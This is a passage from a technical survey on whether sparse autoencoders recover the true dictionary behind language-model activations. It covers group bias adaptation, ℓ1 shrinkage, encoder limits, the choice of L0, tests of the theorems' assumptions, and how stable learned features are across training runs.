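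A single target frequency fails when some columns are much rarer than others. The practical method, group bias adaptation (GBA), divides the neurons into groups whose targets form a geometric sequence, for example from 50% down to 0.1%. Periodically, it lowers the bias of every neuron that fires more often than its group's target, raises the bias of neurons that almost never fire, and leaves the other biases unchanged. In an experiment where half of the 384 columns were rarer than the other half, the single-group version deteriorated once the rare columns occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. GBA still found many of the rare columns when they occurred less than 0.1 times as often.

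Chen and colleagues also compared GBA with TopK, which keeps only the K largest hidden values for each sample. They used a dictionary of 128 columns in 42 dimensions and 8,192 neurons. Half of the samples combined 3 columns and half combined 20, so each column occurred in about 9% of samples. The table gives the share of columns matched by at least one neuron.

| Method | Cosine at least 0.9 | Cosine at least 0.8 |
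|---|---|---|
| GBA, targets from 50% to 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GBA, targets from 1% to 0.1% | 3.9% | 38.3% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 23.4% | 94.5% |
| TopK, K = 30 | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK, K = 20 | 98.4% | 100% |

TopK did badly when K was too large, but the experiment tried no K below 20, even though the average sample has only 11.5 active columns. GBA did far worse than any TopK run when its range of targets missed the true frequency. GBA's advantage is that a range wide enough to cover most frequencies is easy to choose in advance.

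### Group bias adaptation on language models

Chen and colleagues also trained GBA on activations from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the method they ran differs in most respects from the one they analysed.

| | Method in the theorem | Method run on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by gradient | Weights only | Weights, output scales and centring offset |
| Bias | One fixed value | Adjusted toward group targets |
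| Activation | Smooth version of ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Output scale | Tends to zero | Learned |
| Optimizer | Rescaled steps on all samples | AdamW on small batches |
| Width | Above m³ for k = 3 | About 66,000 |
| Dictionary | Gaussian | Unknown |

Once a neuron's input crosses a threshold, JumpReLU passes it on unchanged, while ReLU subtracts the threshold from it. The jump at the threshold violates the theorem's smoothness condition, but GBA worked much better with JumpReLU than with ReLU. Lowering a ReLU neuron's bias also shrinks its output, so more neurons must fire to make up the difference.

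Chen and colleagues argue that the theorem extends to several groups, because neurons that do not interact can be analysed one group at a time. But the balance condition restricts the data, not the neurons, so it stays the same however many groups there are. The extension therefore does not cover dictionaries in which some columns are far rarer than others, which is the case the groups were meant to handle. The width is also far too small for the theorem to apply. Even at k = 3, 66,000 neurons would be enough for only about 40 columns, while the activations have 1,536 dimensions.

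The autoencoders were trained on multilayer perceptron outputs from layers 2, 13 and 26 of a transformer, using about 100 million tokens each from GitHub code and Wikipedia articles. The baselines were an ℓ1 penalty, TopK and single-group bias adaptation. At equal sparsity, GBA reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and clearly better than the other two. Its results changed little with the number of groups once there were at least ten and the highest target was 50%.

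If a method recovers a true dictionary, runs from different random seeds should find the same columns. Ordinary SAEs often fail this test, so Chen and colleagues trained six runs of each method and counted the neurons that had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some neuron in another run. The share was 0.37% for GBA and 0.32% for TopK, or about 240 and 210 of 66,000 neurons. Nearly all of these were in the tenth of neurons with the highest peak activations, where the shares were 3.7% and 3.2%. GBA's advantage is larger than the variation between pairs of runs, but more than 99% of its neurons have no close match in another run. The ℓ1 penalty gave more consistent neurons than GBA by most criteria, and GBA did better only among the 0.05% of neurons with the highest activations.

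This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover neurons that fail to match a column. But it means the experiment gives little evidence of recovery, except perhaps for a few hundred directions.

Chen and colleagues trained GBA on Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and compared it with six other methods using published scores from SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. With L0 near 300, GBA had the highest explained variance (0.902, against 0.871 for the next best) and the lowest absorption score (0.004, against 0.016). Absorption occurs when a neuron for a general property fails to fire on some inputs with that property because a more specific neuron fires instead. GBA was average or below average on several other tests, including removing spurious correlations from a classifier and predicting known properties from a few neurons. None of these scores measures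 recovery directly, since nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model.

GBA also had trouble producing very sparse codes. At an L0 of 133, the lowest reported, 28% of its neurons were dead (they never fired), and its score for removing spurious correlations fell to 0.107, while the other methods scored 0.209 to 0.391. Lower target frequencies left more than half of the neurons dead and did not reduce L0 much further.

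## Where the sparse autoencoder objective misses the true dictionary

When training runs on a language model's activations disagree, the method could be failing or the activations might not follow the sparse model. With synthetic samples y = Ax, where A is known and the codes x are sparse, any failure comes from the loss, the encoder or the settings.

### Shrinkage from the ℓ1 penalty

The classic SAE loss adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared reconstruction error. In the form that Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses, the loss for one sample is

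‖y − Bf‖² + 2λ‖f‖₁,

where the columns of B have length one and the code f has no negative entries. Without the fixed length, training could avoid the penalty by enlarging B and shrinking f.

Suppose a sample contains a single column of A with coefficient x, and B already includes that column. The loss is then (x − f)² + 2λf, which is smallest at f = x − λ, or at f = 0 when x < λ. With λ = 0.2, a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.8, where the loss is 0.36, compared with 0.40 at the true code. A coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and one of 0.1 becomes 0. More samples do not remove this bias, because it comes from the loss.

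Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this effect. He trained a toy network to store 32 sparse features in 8 dimensions, and it kept 22 of them, so the dictionary has n = 8 and m = 22, with about 1.1 nonzeros per sample. He then trained SAEs with 128 hidden units, fixed which units were active on each sample, and adjusted only their values to minimize the reconstruction error. For the SAE with an ℓ1 penalty, the values rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. For a TopK SAE, which has no penalty, the average value changed by 0.05%.

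The penalty can also affect the columns. Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. For two columns, let c be the cosine between them, f₁ and f₂ their coefficients, and f̄₂ the average of f₂. If f₂ is sometimes zero, then −c must lie between the smallest and largest values of f₂/f̄₂ − 1 over the samples where f₁ is zero. For example, if c = 0.6, f₂ must be below 40% of its average in some sample where f₁ is zero. If no such sample exists, mixing the two columns can lower the loss.

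Independent sparse codes pass this test at any angle, because some samples without column 1 also lack column 2, while others contain column 2 strongly. With more columns, the vector of cosines must lie in the convex hull of the normalized codes. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They also assume the best possible code for each sample, which an SAE's encoder may not find.

### Codes distorted by overlapping columns

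Coefficients can shrink even without a penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE that has no offsets, uses the same weights W for encoding and decoding, and minimizes only the reconstruction error. (Its n and n_p are the m and n used here.) Its first theorem states that W = Aᵀ minimizes this loss if the dictionary's overlapping columns form opposite pairs or regular polygons and the SAE has at least m hidden units.

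In their example, the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The sample is (0.5, 0.2), so the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The largest coefficient has shrunk to 0.2 and another has vanished, although the reconstruction is perfect and the dictionary is correct. Sparse recovery would do no better, because the last two columns are opposites and the sample determines only the difference between their coefficients. ℓ1 minimization also returns (0.5, 0.2, 0).

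The second example has three columns 120 degrees apart and the code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The columns add up to zero, so the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) gives the same sample, and sparse recovery finds this code. The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), so it also loses the second coefficient, which can be recovered from the sample.

The first theorem is not exactly true for this triangle if columns ever occur together. The sample a₁ + a₂ gives hidden values of ½, ½ and 0, so the SAE reconstructs it at half its length. A small increase in the scale of W reduces this error in proportion to the increase, while the error on samples with one column grows only with the square of the increase. So W = Aᵀ is not even a local minimum. The theorem does hold for opposite pairs, which the SAE reconstructs exactly.

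Full recovery of the codes requires what Cui and colleagues call extreme sparsity. They let θ go to zero, so that almost every nonzero sample contains a single column, and assume that no two columns have a positive inner product. The correct hidden unit then receives the true coefficient, every other unit receives zero or less, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero. In this limit, W = Aᵀ is optimal, and it is the unique optimum if the SAE has exactly m units.

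Both assumptions are restrictive. The clustering algorithms for overcomplete dictionaries allow codes with many nonzeros, while the theorem assumes that the average number of nonzeros per sample goes to zero. The theorem also excludes any dictionary with m > 2n, because n-dimensional space can contain at most 2n nonzero vectors with no positive inner products between them. In random dictionaries, about half the pairs of columns violate this condition. Cui and colleagues' own simulation, with 200 columns in 20 dimensions, is also outside the theorem, but it showed the predicted trend, with each hidden unit responding to fewer columns as the codes became sparser.

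Cui and colleagues address this problem by reweighting the loss. The SAE minimizes ‖Ae‖², where e is the error in the code, while an ideal loss would minimize ‖e‖². In the example with opposite columns, e = (0, 0.8, 0.8), so ‖e‖² is 1.28 but ‖Ae‖² is zero. They multiply each coordinate of the reconstruction error by its own weight, which is smaller for coordinates that mix more columns. Since A is unknown, they choose the weights from the variance of each coordinate.

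In their simulations, reweighting lowered the error in the codes when the codes were not very sparse, and left the reconstruction about as good as before. On the language model Pythia-160M, the average score for how well a written description predicts a unit's activations rose by 3.8 percentage points across twelve layers, but that score does not measure recovery. Reweighting also cannot help in the example with opposite columns, because the reconstruction error there is zero whatever the weights.

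### Zero loss without the dictionary

An SAE can reconstruct its data perfectly with the wrong columns. For example, if the true dictionary has columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), an SAE could have three hidden units that encode and decode with the directions (0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The sample (1, 0) gives hidden values 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and the reconstruction is exactly (1, 0). The SAE also reconstructs (0, 1) exactly, although none of its directions has a cosine above 0.8 with either column.

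*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes this problem in general. Its authors, Tang and colleagues, approximate the loss for rare columns by

Σ M_d ‖a_d − Dσ(Ea_d)‖²,

where E is the encoder, D the decoder, σ the activation function and M_d a weight for how often and how strongly column a_d occurs alone. The loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every column on its own. With more hidden units than columns, many different dictionaries can satisfy this.

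A sparsity limit excludes some wrong solutions. The wrong solution above has two active units per sample and an ℓ1 norm of 1.4, while the true dictionary needs one unit and a norm of 1. If only one unit may fire and the sample is a single column of the true dictionary, zero loss forces the active unit's decoder column to point along that column. The encoder is still not fully determined, because it only has to give the active unit the right value and keep the others off.

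As long as the same units fire on the same columns, the approximate loss is also biconvex, meaning it is convex in D with E fixed and convex in E with D fixed. But it is not convex in both together, and changing E can switch units on or off, which turns the loss into a different biconvex function.

A two-column example shows how training can get stuck. Suppose the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one unit can be active per sample. The first unit has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder column (½, ½), and the second unit is all zeros. Either column gives the first unit a value of 1, so the reconstruction is always (½, ½) and the total loss is 1, although the true dictionary has loss 0. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. Small changes to both cannot lower it either, because the first unit would still have the larger value on every sample. With plain ReLU,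 both units could be active, and a small change to the second unit's encoder and decoder together would lower the loss.

Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common. For every way of dividing the columns into groups that hidden units can represent, with at least one group of two or more, there is a point of positive loss, called a partial minimum, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss. A partial minimum need not be a local minimum, as the ReLU case shows, so the theorem does not prove that gradient descent stops there. Unlike the fourth-moment objective for tight frames, the SAE loss has no guarantee against bad local optima.

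The bound on the approximation error is also loose. The error is at most m²θ²C, where C is the largest reconstruction error on any sample. The theorem allows θ up to 1/m, where this bound equals C and is uninformative.

### A benchmark and the effect of anchoring

Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench, which generates samples from a known dictionary with m = 1,000 columns in n = 768 dimensions. Each column is active in about 1% of samples, ten times the density the approximation theorem allows, so k is about 10. The SAEs have 16,000 hidden units, and a column counts as recovered if its cosine with some unit's encoder weights exceeds 0.95.

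They also tested feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some units toward known columns. The table shows the results for the non-anchor columns. BatchTopK selects the largest hidden values across a whole batch, so the number of active units can vary between samples. The Matryoshka SAE trains at several sparsity levels at once.

| Method | Columns recovered | With anchoring | Average best cosine | With anchoring |
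|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |

The methods that fix the number of active units recover most of the dictionary, even though the loss has other solutions. Anchoring adds three to five percentage points to recovery, but the anchors are true columns, which nobody has for a real model. For image embeddings, Tang and colleagues instead used each image class's average embedding as an anchor, and the share of matched class averages rose from 0% to about 24%. This shows that anchoring moves an SAE toward the chosen directions, but not that those directions are the true ones.

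The zeros in the table may overstate the failure of the other two methods, because the score uses encoder weights rather than decoder columns. The best encoder weights for detecting a column don't have to point in the same direction as that column, since they should also suppress overlapping columns.

### What one matrix multiplication can decode

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that if an overcomplete dictionary satisfies RIP and codes have up to k ≥ 2 nonzeros, no SAE encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity can always return the optimal code. (They write N, M and K for m, n and k.) They call the difference between the encoder's codes and the optimal ones the amortisation gap, since the encoder spreads the computation needed for optimization over all samples. According to *The Independence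 Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

Suppose the dictionary consists of the three columns 120 degrees apart, all coefficients are nonnegative, and at most two are nonzero. Every sample in the plane then has exactly one such code, so perfect decoding is possible. Column a₁ is active in every sample that points less than 120 degrees to either side of it, a range of 240 degrees. But a hidden unit fires on one side of a straight line, which covers at most 180 degrees of directions, so no choice of encoder weights can detect a₁ correctly in every sample.

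This is consistent with the earlier proof that a ReLU layer can identify supports, because that proof assumes an incoherent dictionary and few nonzero coefficients. Even under those assumptions, the layer's coefficients are slightly wrong, because each unit also picks up contributions from the sample's other columns, which overlap with its own.

How many nonzeros a single step can handle depends on whether it must work for every sample. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, compares the two cases. (He writes d for n.) To read off every possible code with k nonzeros within a fixed error, a linear decoder needs n of order about k² log m, as other researchers proved in 2026. For a random dictionary and a support chosen independently of it, Vompa shows that order k log m is enough. Without noise, his condition is

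n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

where ε is the permitted error in each coefficient and δ the chance of failure.

With n = 10,000, m = 100,000, δ = 0.01 and all coefficients equal to 1, a threshold at ½ needs ε = 0.5. The condition then holds for k up to 74, far above the worst-case incoherence limit of about 7 but far below the roughly 2,000 at which ℓ1 minimization starts to fail on random problems. Small coefficients are much harder to detect. If some are only 0.1, ε must be 0.05 and the condition fails even for k = 1. Detection may still succeed, because the condition is only sufficient.

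Extra decoding steps can use the residual to correct the interference. Vompa compared a one-step TopK encoder with two iterative encoders on activations from an image model and from the language model Qwen3-4B. The first, matching pursuit, picks the best column, subtracts its contribution and repeats. The second repeatedly corrects all coefficients and keeps the largest few. On the image model, both iterative encoders raised the explained variance from 0.70 to about 0.76. On the language model, replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.100 for TopK, 0.041 for matching pursuit and 0.132 for 16 rounds of the second method. Iterative decoding does not always help, and the true codes in this experiment are unknown.

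### Correct columns with wrong codes

A correct dictionary does not ensure correct codes. O'Neill and colleagues isolated the encoder's effect by giving every method the true dictionary. Their main experiments used m = 16, n = 8 and k = 3, and scored codes by their correlation with the true ones. A trained SAE encoder did worst. A small neural network with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher, and optimizing the code separately for each sample, starting from the SAE's code, did best. The gap was larger at m = 1,000, n = 200 and k = 20.

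The encoder can also make the learned dictionary worse. One experiment, with only about 1,000 training samples, required the methods to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Ordinary sparse coding, which optimizes each code, beat the SAE by about 10% on the dictionary and by more than 10% on the codes.

Bal found a more extreme case in his toy network. His best TopK SAE matched all 22 columns with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. But for two of them, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, the matched unit never fired when the feature was present. The toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one decoder column for each pair. The unit for that column fires only on positive values, so it detects one feature of the pair and never the other.

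A recovery score can safely ignore a column's sign when codes are signed, but when codes are nonnegative, a and −a are different columns, and such a score can count one unit as two recoveries. In a worse SAE, trained with 13 active units per sample, three of the 18 matched columns never fired.

### The wrong number of active units

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the choice of L0 can also change which dictionary the loss favours. Its larger test has 50 perpendicular columns in 100 dimensions, so the dictionary is not even overcomplete. The columns occur with different frequencies, their occurrences are correlated, and a sample contains 11 of them on average. An SAE trained with L0 = 11 on 15 million samples recovered the columns exactly.

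With L0 = 5, every learned column was a mixture. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true columns and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A better optimizer would not fix this, because the true dictionary is not a minimum of the loss.

A small case shows why. Let a₁ and a₂ be perpendicular, with coefficients of 1. Out of 100 samples, 10 contain a₁ alone, 10 contain a₂ alone, 10 contain both and 70 are empty. If only one unit may fire and there is no offset, the true dictionary misses one column in each of the 10 joint samples, for a total squared error of 10. Now tilt the first decoder column toward a₂ by an angle φ and let it handle the joint samples. The total becomes

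10 sin²φ + 10(1 − sin 2φ),

which is smallest at about 32 degrees, where it is 3.8. For small φ, the gain on the joint samples is proportional to φ, while the cost on the samples with a₁ alone is proportional only to φ². The true dictionary is therefore never optimal under this limit. If two units may fire, it has zero error and nothing is gained by tilting. This failure is separate from cases in which correlated or hierarchical columns make the dictionary itself ambiguous.

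Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below its true value, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the SAE objective. In their tests, an SAE that started with L0 = 20 and moved gradually to 11 found the right columns, while one that started at 2 did not fully recover. Setting L0 = 18 produced some mixed columns but left many correct ones.

Setting L0 too high does more damage when the dictionary is overcomplete. Bal's toy data have only about 1.1 nonzeros per sample, and he trained SAEs at several L0 values above that. The table gives averages over three runs.

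| Method | L0 | Reconstruction error | Columns recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

Reconstruction improves steadily as recovery of the true dictionary falls sharply. The data have eight dimensions, and nine suitably placed columns can express any eight-dimensional vector with nonnegative coefficients. Once L0 reaches 9, the loss therefore does little to favor the true columns over others.

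SAEs are often compared by reconstruction error at a given L0. When that L0 is below the true value, the comparison can favour a wrong dictionary over the true one, as it did at L0 = 5 in the test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They suggest choosing L0 by the average absolute cosine between decoder columns, since mixed columns overlap more. In their tests with 50 perpendicular columns, this average was lowest at the true value of 11.

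## Whether language-model activations meet the assumptions

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, or whether it has one, so the best available check is to test whether its activations have the properties the theorems assume. Nearly all published measurements of these properties come from trained SAEs, which limits what we can conclude from them.

### One SAE against the theorems

*Gemma Scope* (2024) describes Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, an activation at layer 12 has n = 2,304 entries, and each token supplies one sample. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the training data as 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16,384 units and 16 billion for those with about a million. If the true dictionary is as wide as the narrower SAEs, m = 16,384 and p = 4 billion.

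The sparsity k has no comparable published value, because whoever trains the SAE chooses it. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for JumpReLU SAEs of this width on the same layer, with L0 between 19 and 314. The table compares these values with √n, √n/log n, and the number of samples in the clustering theorem of Arora, Ge and Moitra. It drops all constants, uses natural logarithms, and sets μ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶.

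| L0 | At most √n = 48 | At most √n/log n = 6.2 | Samples for clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | yes | no | 67 million |
| 38 | yes | no | 230 million |
| 68 | no | no | 740 million |
| 150 | no | no | 3.6 billion |
| 314 | no | no | 16 billion |

The 4 billion tokens are enough for all but the densest SAE, but none of the SAEs meets the theorem's sparsity limit, which is 6.2 if μ = 1. Random columns of this number and dimension have μ of about 6, which lowers the limit to about 1. The neurally plausible rule and NOODL have the same limit. They also need a starting estimate within about 1/log n = 0.13 of A, while SAE training normally starts from random weights.

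Wider SAEs are trained on less data than the clustering formula requires. At m = 1,048,576, the requirement is lowest at k = 32, where it is about 30 billion samples, nearly twice the 16 billion tokens used. Tokens from the same document are also not independent, so the effective number of samples is smaller than the token count.

Two other theorems don't apply because of their conditions on the dictionary's width m. The fourth-moment landscape result for tight frames requires m below 3n, or 6,912, and SPORADIC requires m above n log² n, or about 138,000. At that width, SPORADIC's limit on mk allows fewer than one nonzero per sample.

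The reconstruction error does not identify a true k. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that TopK SAEs on GPT-2 (n = 768) explained 86.2%, 88.2%, 89.2% and 90.2% of the variance at k = 32, 48, 64 and 80. The gains continue throughout this range, and they would continue even if the remainder were pure noise, because among 16,384 random columns in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given residual typically removes about 2% of its energy.

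### Angles between the columns

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) plots the inner products between the columns of standard SAE dictionaries and finds a sharp peak at zero, which suggests incoherence, though random columns would give a similar plot. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) measures the average squared inner product and cites Welch's lower bounds on it. For 16,384 columns in 2,304 dimensions, the simplest bound puts the root-mean-square inner product at 0.019 or more. Random columns give about 0.021, so this average can hardly show that a dictionary is better than random. It can also be low when a few pairs of columns are nearly parallel, which the incoherence theorems don't allow.

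The largest inner product has the opposite weakness, because one close pair can make a good dictionary look bad. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore uses the Babel function, which is the largest total of absolute inner products between one column and any r others. Suppose one pair of columns has inner product 0.4 and all other pairs have 0.02. The bound based on the largest inner product guarantees sparse recovery only for k = 1. Joel Tropp's condition, that the values of the Babel function at k − 1 and k sum to less than 1, guarantees it up to k = 6.

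Neither measure helps with pairs of columns that point in nearly opposite directions. Trained SAE dictionaries often contain both a column and approximately its negative, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, citing earlier work. The inner product of such a pair is close to −1, so μ is close to √n and the incoherence theorems give no guarantee.

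Close columns matter less if they never occur in the same sample, so Nelson and colleagues require RIP only for combinations of columns that do occur. Their condition uses the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the columns active in either of two samples. These eigenvalues would all equal 1 if the columns were perpendicular. The dictionary has approximate RIP at level δ if the eigenvalues stay between 1 − δ and 1 + δ for practically every pair of samples.

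They measured the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 on Pythia-160M, a small language model with n = 768, using SAEs with m = 4,096 and k = 40. To approximate the hardest combinations, they took the 80 columns with the largest coefficients on each sample. A standard TopK SAE scored 0.183. Random columns should score about 79/768 = 0.103, and the columns learned from their synthetic data, which used a random dictionary, scored 0.098 to 0.106. Adding a training penalty on this quantity lowered the score on Pythia to 0.114.

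Dictionaries learned from activations can thus be nearly as well conditioned as random ones on the combinations of columns that occur. But δ must be at least the largest deviation, which is at least the root-mean-square deviation, so δ is at least about 0.43 for the standard SAE and 0.34 with the penalty. The first convergence theorem for alternating minimization requires δ₂ₖ below 0.1, and SPORADIC requires it below 1/8. Even random columns would exceed these limits, because the Gram matrix of 80 random columns in 768 dimensions has eigenvalues from about 0.46 to 1.75. The result is weaker than the name suggests, though it rules out severe overlap among columns that are active together.

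### How often features occur, and with which others

Most theorems assume that the columns occur about equally often. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, with k = 64 and 16,384 units, a unit fires on 0.39% of tokens on average. The units that reappear in nearly every training run average 0.44%, and those that almost never reappear average 0.18%. Firing frequencies also have a long tail that these averages don't show. When Chen and colleagues trained GBA on Qwen2.5-1.5B, several neurons fired more often than the highest target frequency in any group.

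A single very common column can break the clustering algorithm. Suppose samples u and v both contain a column that is active in half of all samples, and w does not. With k = 19 and m = 16,384, another sample connects to u and v through that column half the time, and to w through some other column about 2% of the time. About 1% of samples are therefore common neighbours of all three. This is far above the algorithm's threshold of about 0.01%, so it would wrongly classify w as containing the column.

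Co-occurrence is harder to measure. Language contains many hierarchies, such as a general feature for words starting with L and a specific feature for the word "lion". Suppose the specific feature occurs only with the general one, and the general one has average frequency. With k = 68 and m = 16,384, the two then occur together about 240 times as often as they would if they were independent, while the clustering theorem allows only a constant factor.

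SAE codes are a poor way to find such pairs. Because the specific feature is always zero when the general one is, Dorrell's condition for an optimal dictionary under the ℓ1 loss requires the cosine between their columns to be 1, so the dictionary can't have separate columns for the two features, even if the model uses both. Low co-occurrence between SAE units may therefore be a result of SAE training.

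### Signs, small coefficients and the remainder

Most of the theorems assume that coefficients are as often negative as positive. ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs allow only nonnegative coefficients, and Chen and colleagues assume that the true codes are nonnegative too. If they are, the clustering algorithm has to be run in its version for coefficients with nonzero mean, which allows k only up to about n^(1/4), or about 7 for Gemma-2-2B.

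The opposing pairs of columns suggest that some directions have both positive and negative coefficients. Nelson and colleagues tested this with AbsTopK, a rule that keeps the k coefficients largest in absolute value, along with their signs. AbsTopK lowered the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.318 on synthetic data with signed codes, but raised it slightly on Pythia-160M, from 0.166 to 0.177, even though it can use each column in both directions. Signed directions may be a minority in Pythia-160M. In earlier work, however, AbsTopK reduced the error, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the disagreement.

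Many theorems also require every nonzero coefficient to be larger than some constant. In the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, each unit learns a positive JumpReLU threshold, so its nonzero coefficients always exceed that threshold, whatever the activations are like. Any smaller true coefficient ends up in the reconstruction error.

That error is sizable, at about 11% of the variance for Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAE. The theorems that allow noise assume that it has no structure, but there are signs that this error does. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the usual one-step encoder with a five-step one on Pythia-160M, the error fell from 0.179 to 0.148 at the same width and k, so the same number of columns could express part of what the simpler SAE missed. A better encoder also fits noise more closely, so this result does not show how much of the error is signal.

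### Directions that are not sparse columns

Some units in trained SAEs fire on a large share of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* ("latent" is another word for a hidden unit), Sun and Stolfo (2025) argue that these dense units seem to come from the activations themselves rather than being a side effect of training. When they removed the subspace spanned by the dense units from the activations and trained new SAEs on what remained, this suppressed new dense units. Many dense units form opposing pairs that together reconstruct one direction in both signs.

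Sun and Stolfo also found plausible functions for these units. Some track position in the text, some bind information to its context, and others mark parts of speech, regulate output entropy or reconstruct a principal component. The activations thus appear to contain, alongside any sparse part, a dense, low-dimensional part that y = Ax with sparse x does not describe. An algorithm could first remove the dense subspace, as Sun and Stolfo did, and treat the rest as sparse. None of the theorems covers this procedure, and the remainder might still violate other assumptions.

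A feature may also need more than one dimension. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites work by Engels and colleagues suggesting that some features are irreducibly nonlinear. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a point on a smooth circle within a plane. An SAE can approximate the circle with, for example, seven evenly spaced columns, but any rotation of the seven does about as well. A second training run could learn columns up to 26 degrees away from the first run's, and both sets would be right in that they span the same plane.

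Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism with a known dictionary in 32 dimensions. It had 80 generic columns and 20 columns confined to one plane, and each sample was an unweighted sum of eight columns. TopK SAEs found the generic columns in almost every run, while the columns in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The learned columns still recovered the plane itself. This dictionary is also far from incoherent, because at least two of any 20 directions in a plane are within 18 degrees of each other.

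Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The columns that rarely reappear across runs have an effective rank of about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable columns. The main directions of the unstable columns in one run also describe the unstable columns in other runs well. They caution that this does not prove that every unstable column arises from a shared subspace.

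### What other training runs find

Other methods besides GBA also learn columns that depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize the weights. They matched each unit in one SAE to a unit in the other and counted the pair as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 units trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their units, and SAEs with 131,072 units trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

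Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched units only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the units in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched units had clear explanations, so a single run probably misses interpretable features. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while wider SAEs and larger k reduced it. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so they can't be used to detect this problem.

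Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated, for each unit, the probability that another run finds a decoder column whose cosine with the unit's own is at least 0.7. They call a unit stable if this happens in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it happens in at most 5%. The table shows some of their results at 16,384 units.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
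|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

For TopK SAEs of the same width on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 56% of units were stable and 1.3% unstable. More data does not remove the instability. On GPT-2, the unstable share fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, well past the 650 million or so samples that the clustering formula gives for this width and k = 64. The unstable units also matter less. Masking four times as many unstable units as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

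A cosine of 0.7 is a loose criterion. It allows an angle of 46 degrees, or a distance of about 0.77, while the local convergence theorems require a starting estimate within about 0.13. The seven columns on the circle would count as reappearing in every run, although their positions are arbitrary. Units with a low cosine can also respond to the same pattern. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which learns dictionaries by sparse coding instead of training an SAE, describes a unit whose closest matches in two other runs had cosines of only 0.65 and 0.79, but whose top-activating texts showed the same pattern in all three runs.

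Stability does not imply correctness either. The ℓ1 SAEs were the most stable in the table, but in the synthetic benchmarks they recovered fewer true columns than TopK SAEs at a similar L0. A method can make the same mistake in every run, such as the shrinkage from the ℓ1 penalty.

### A proof of agreement and its limits

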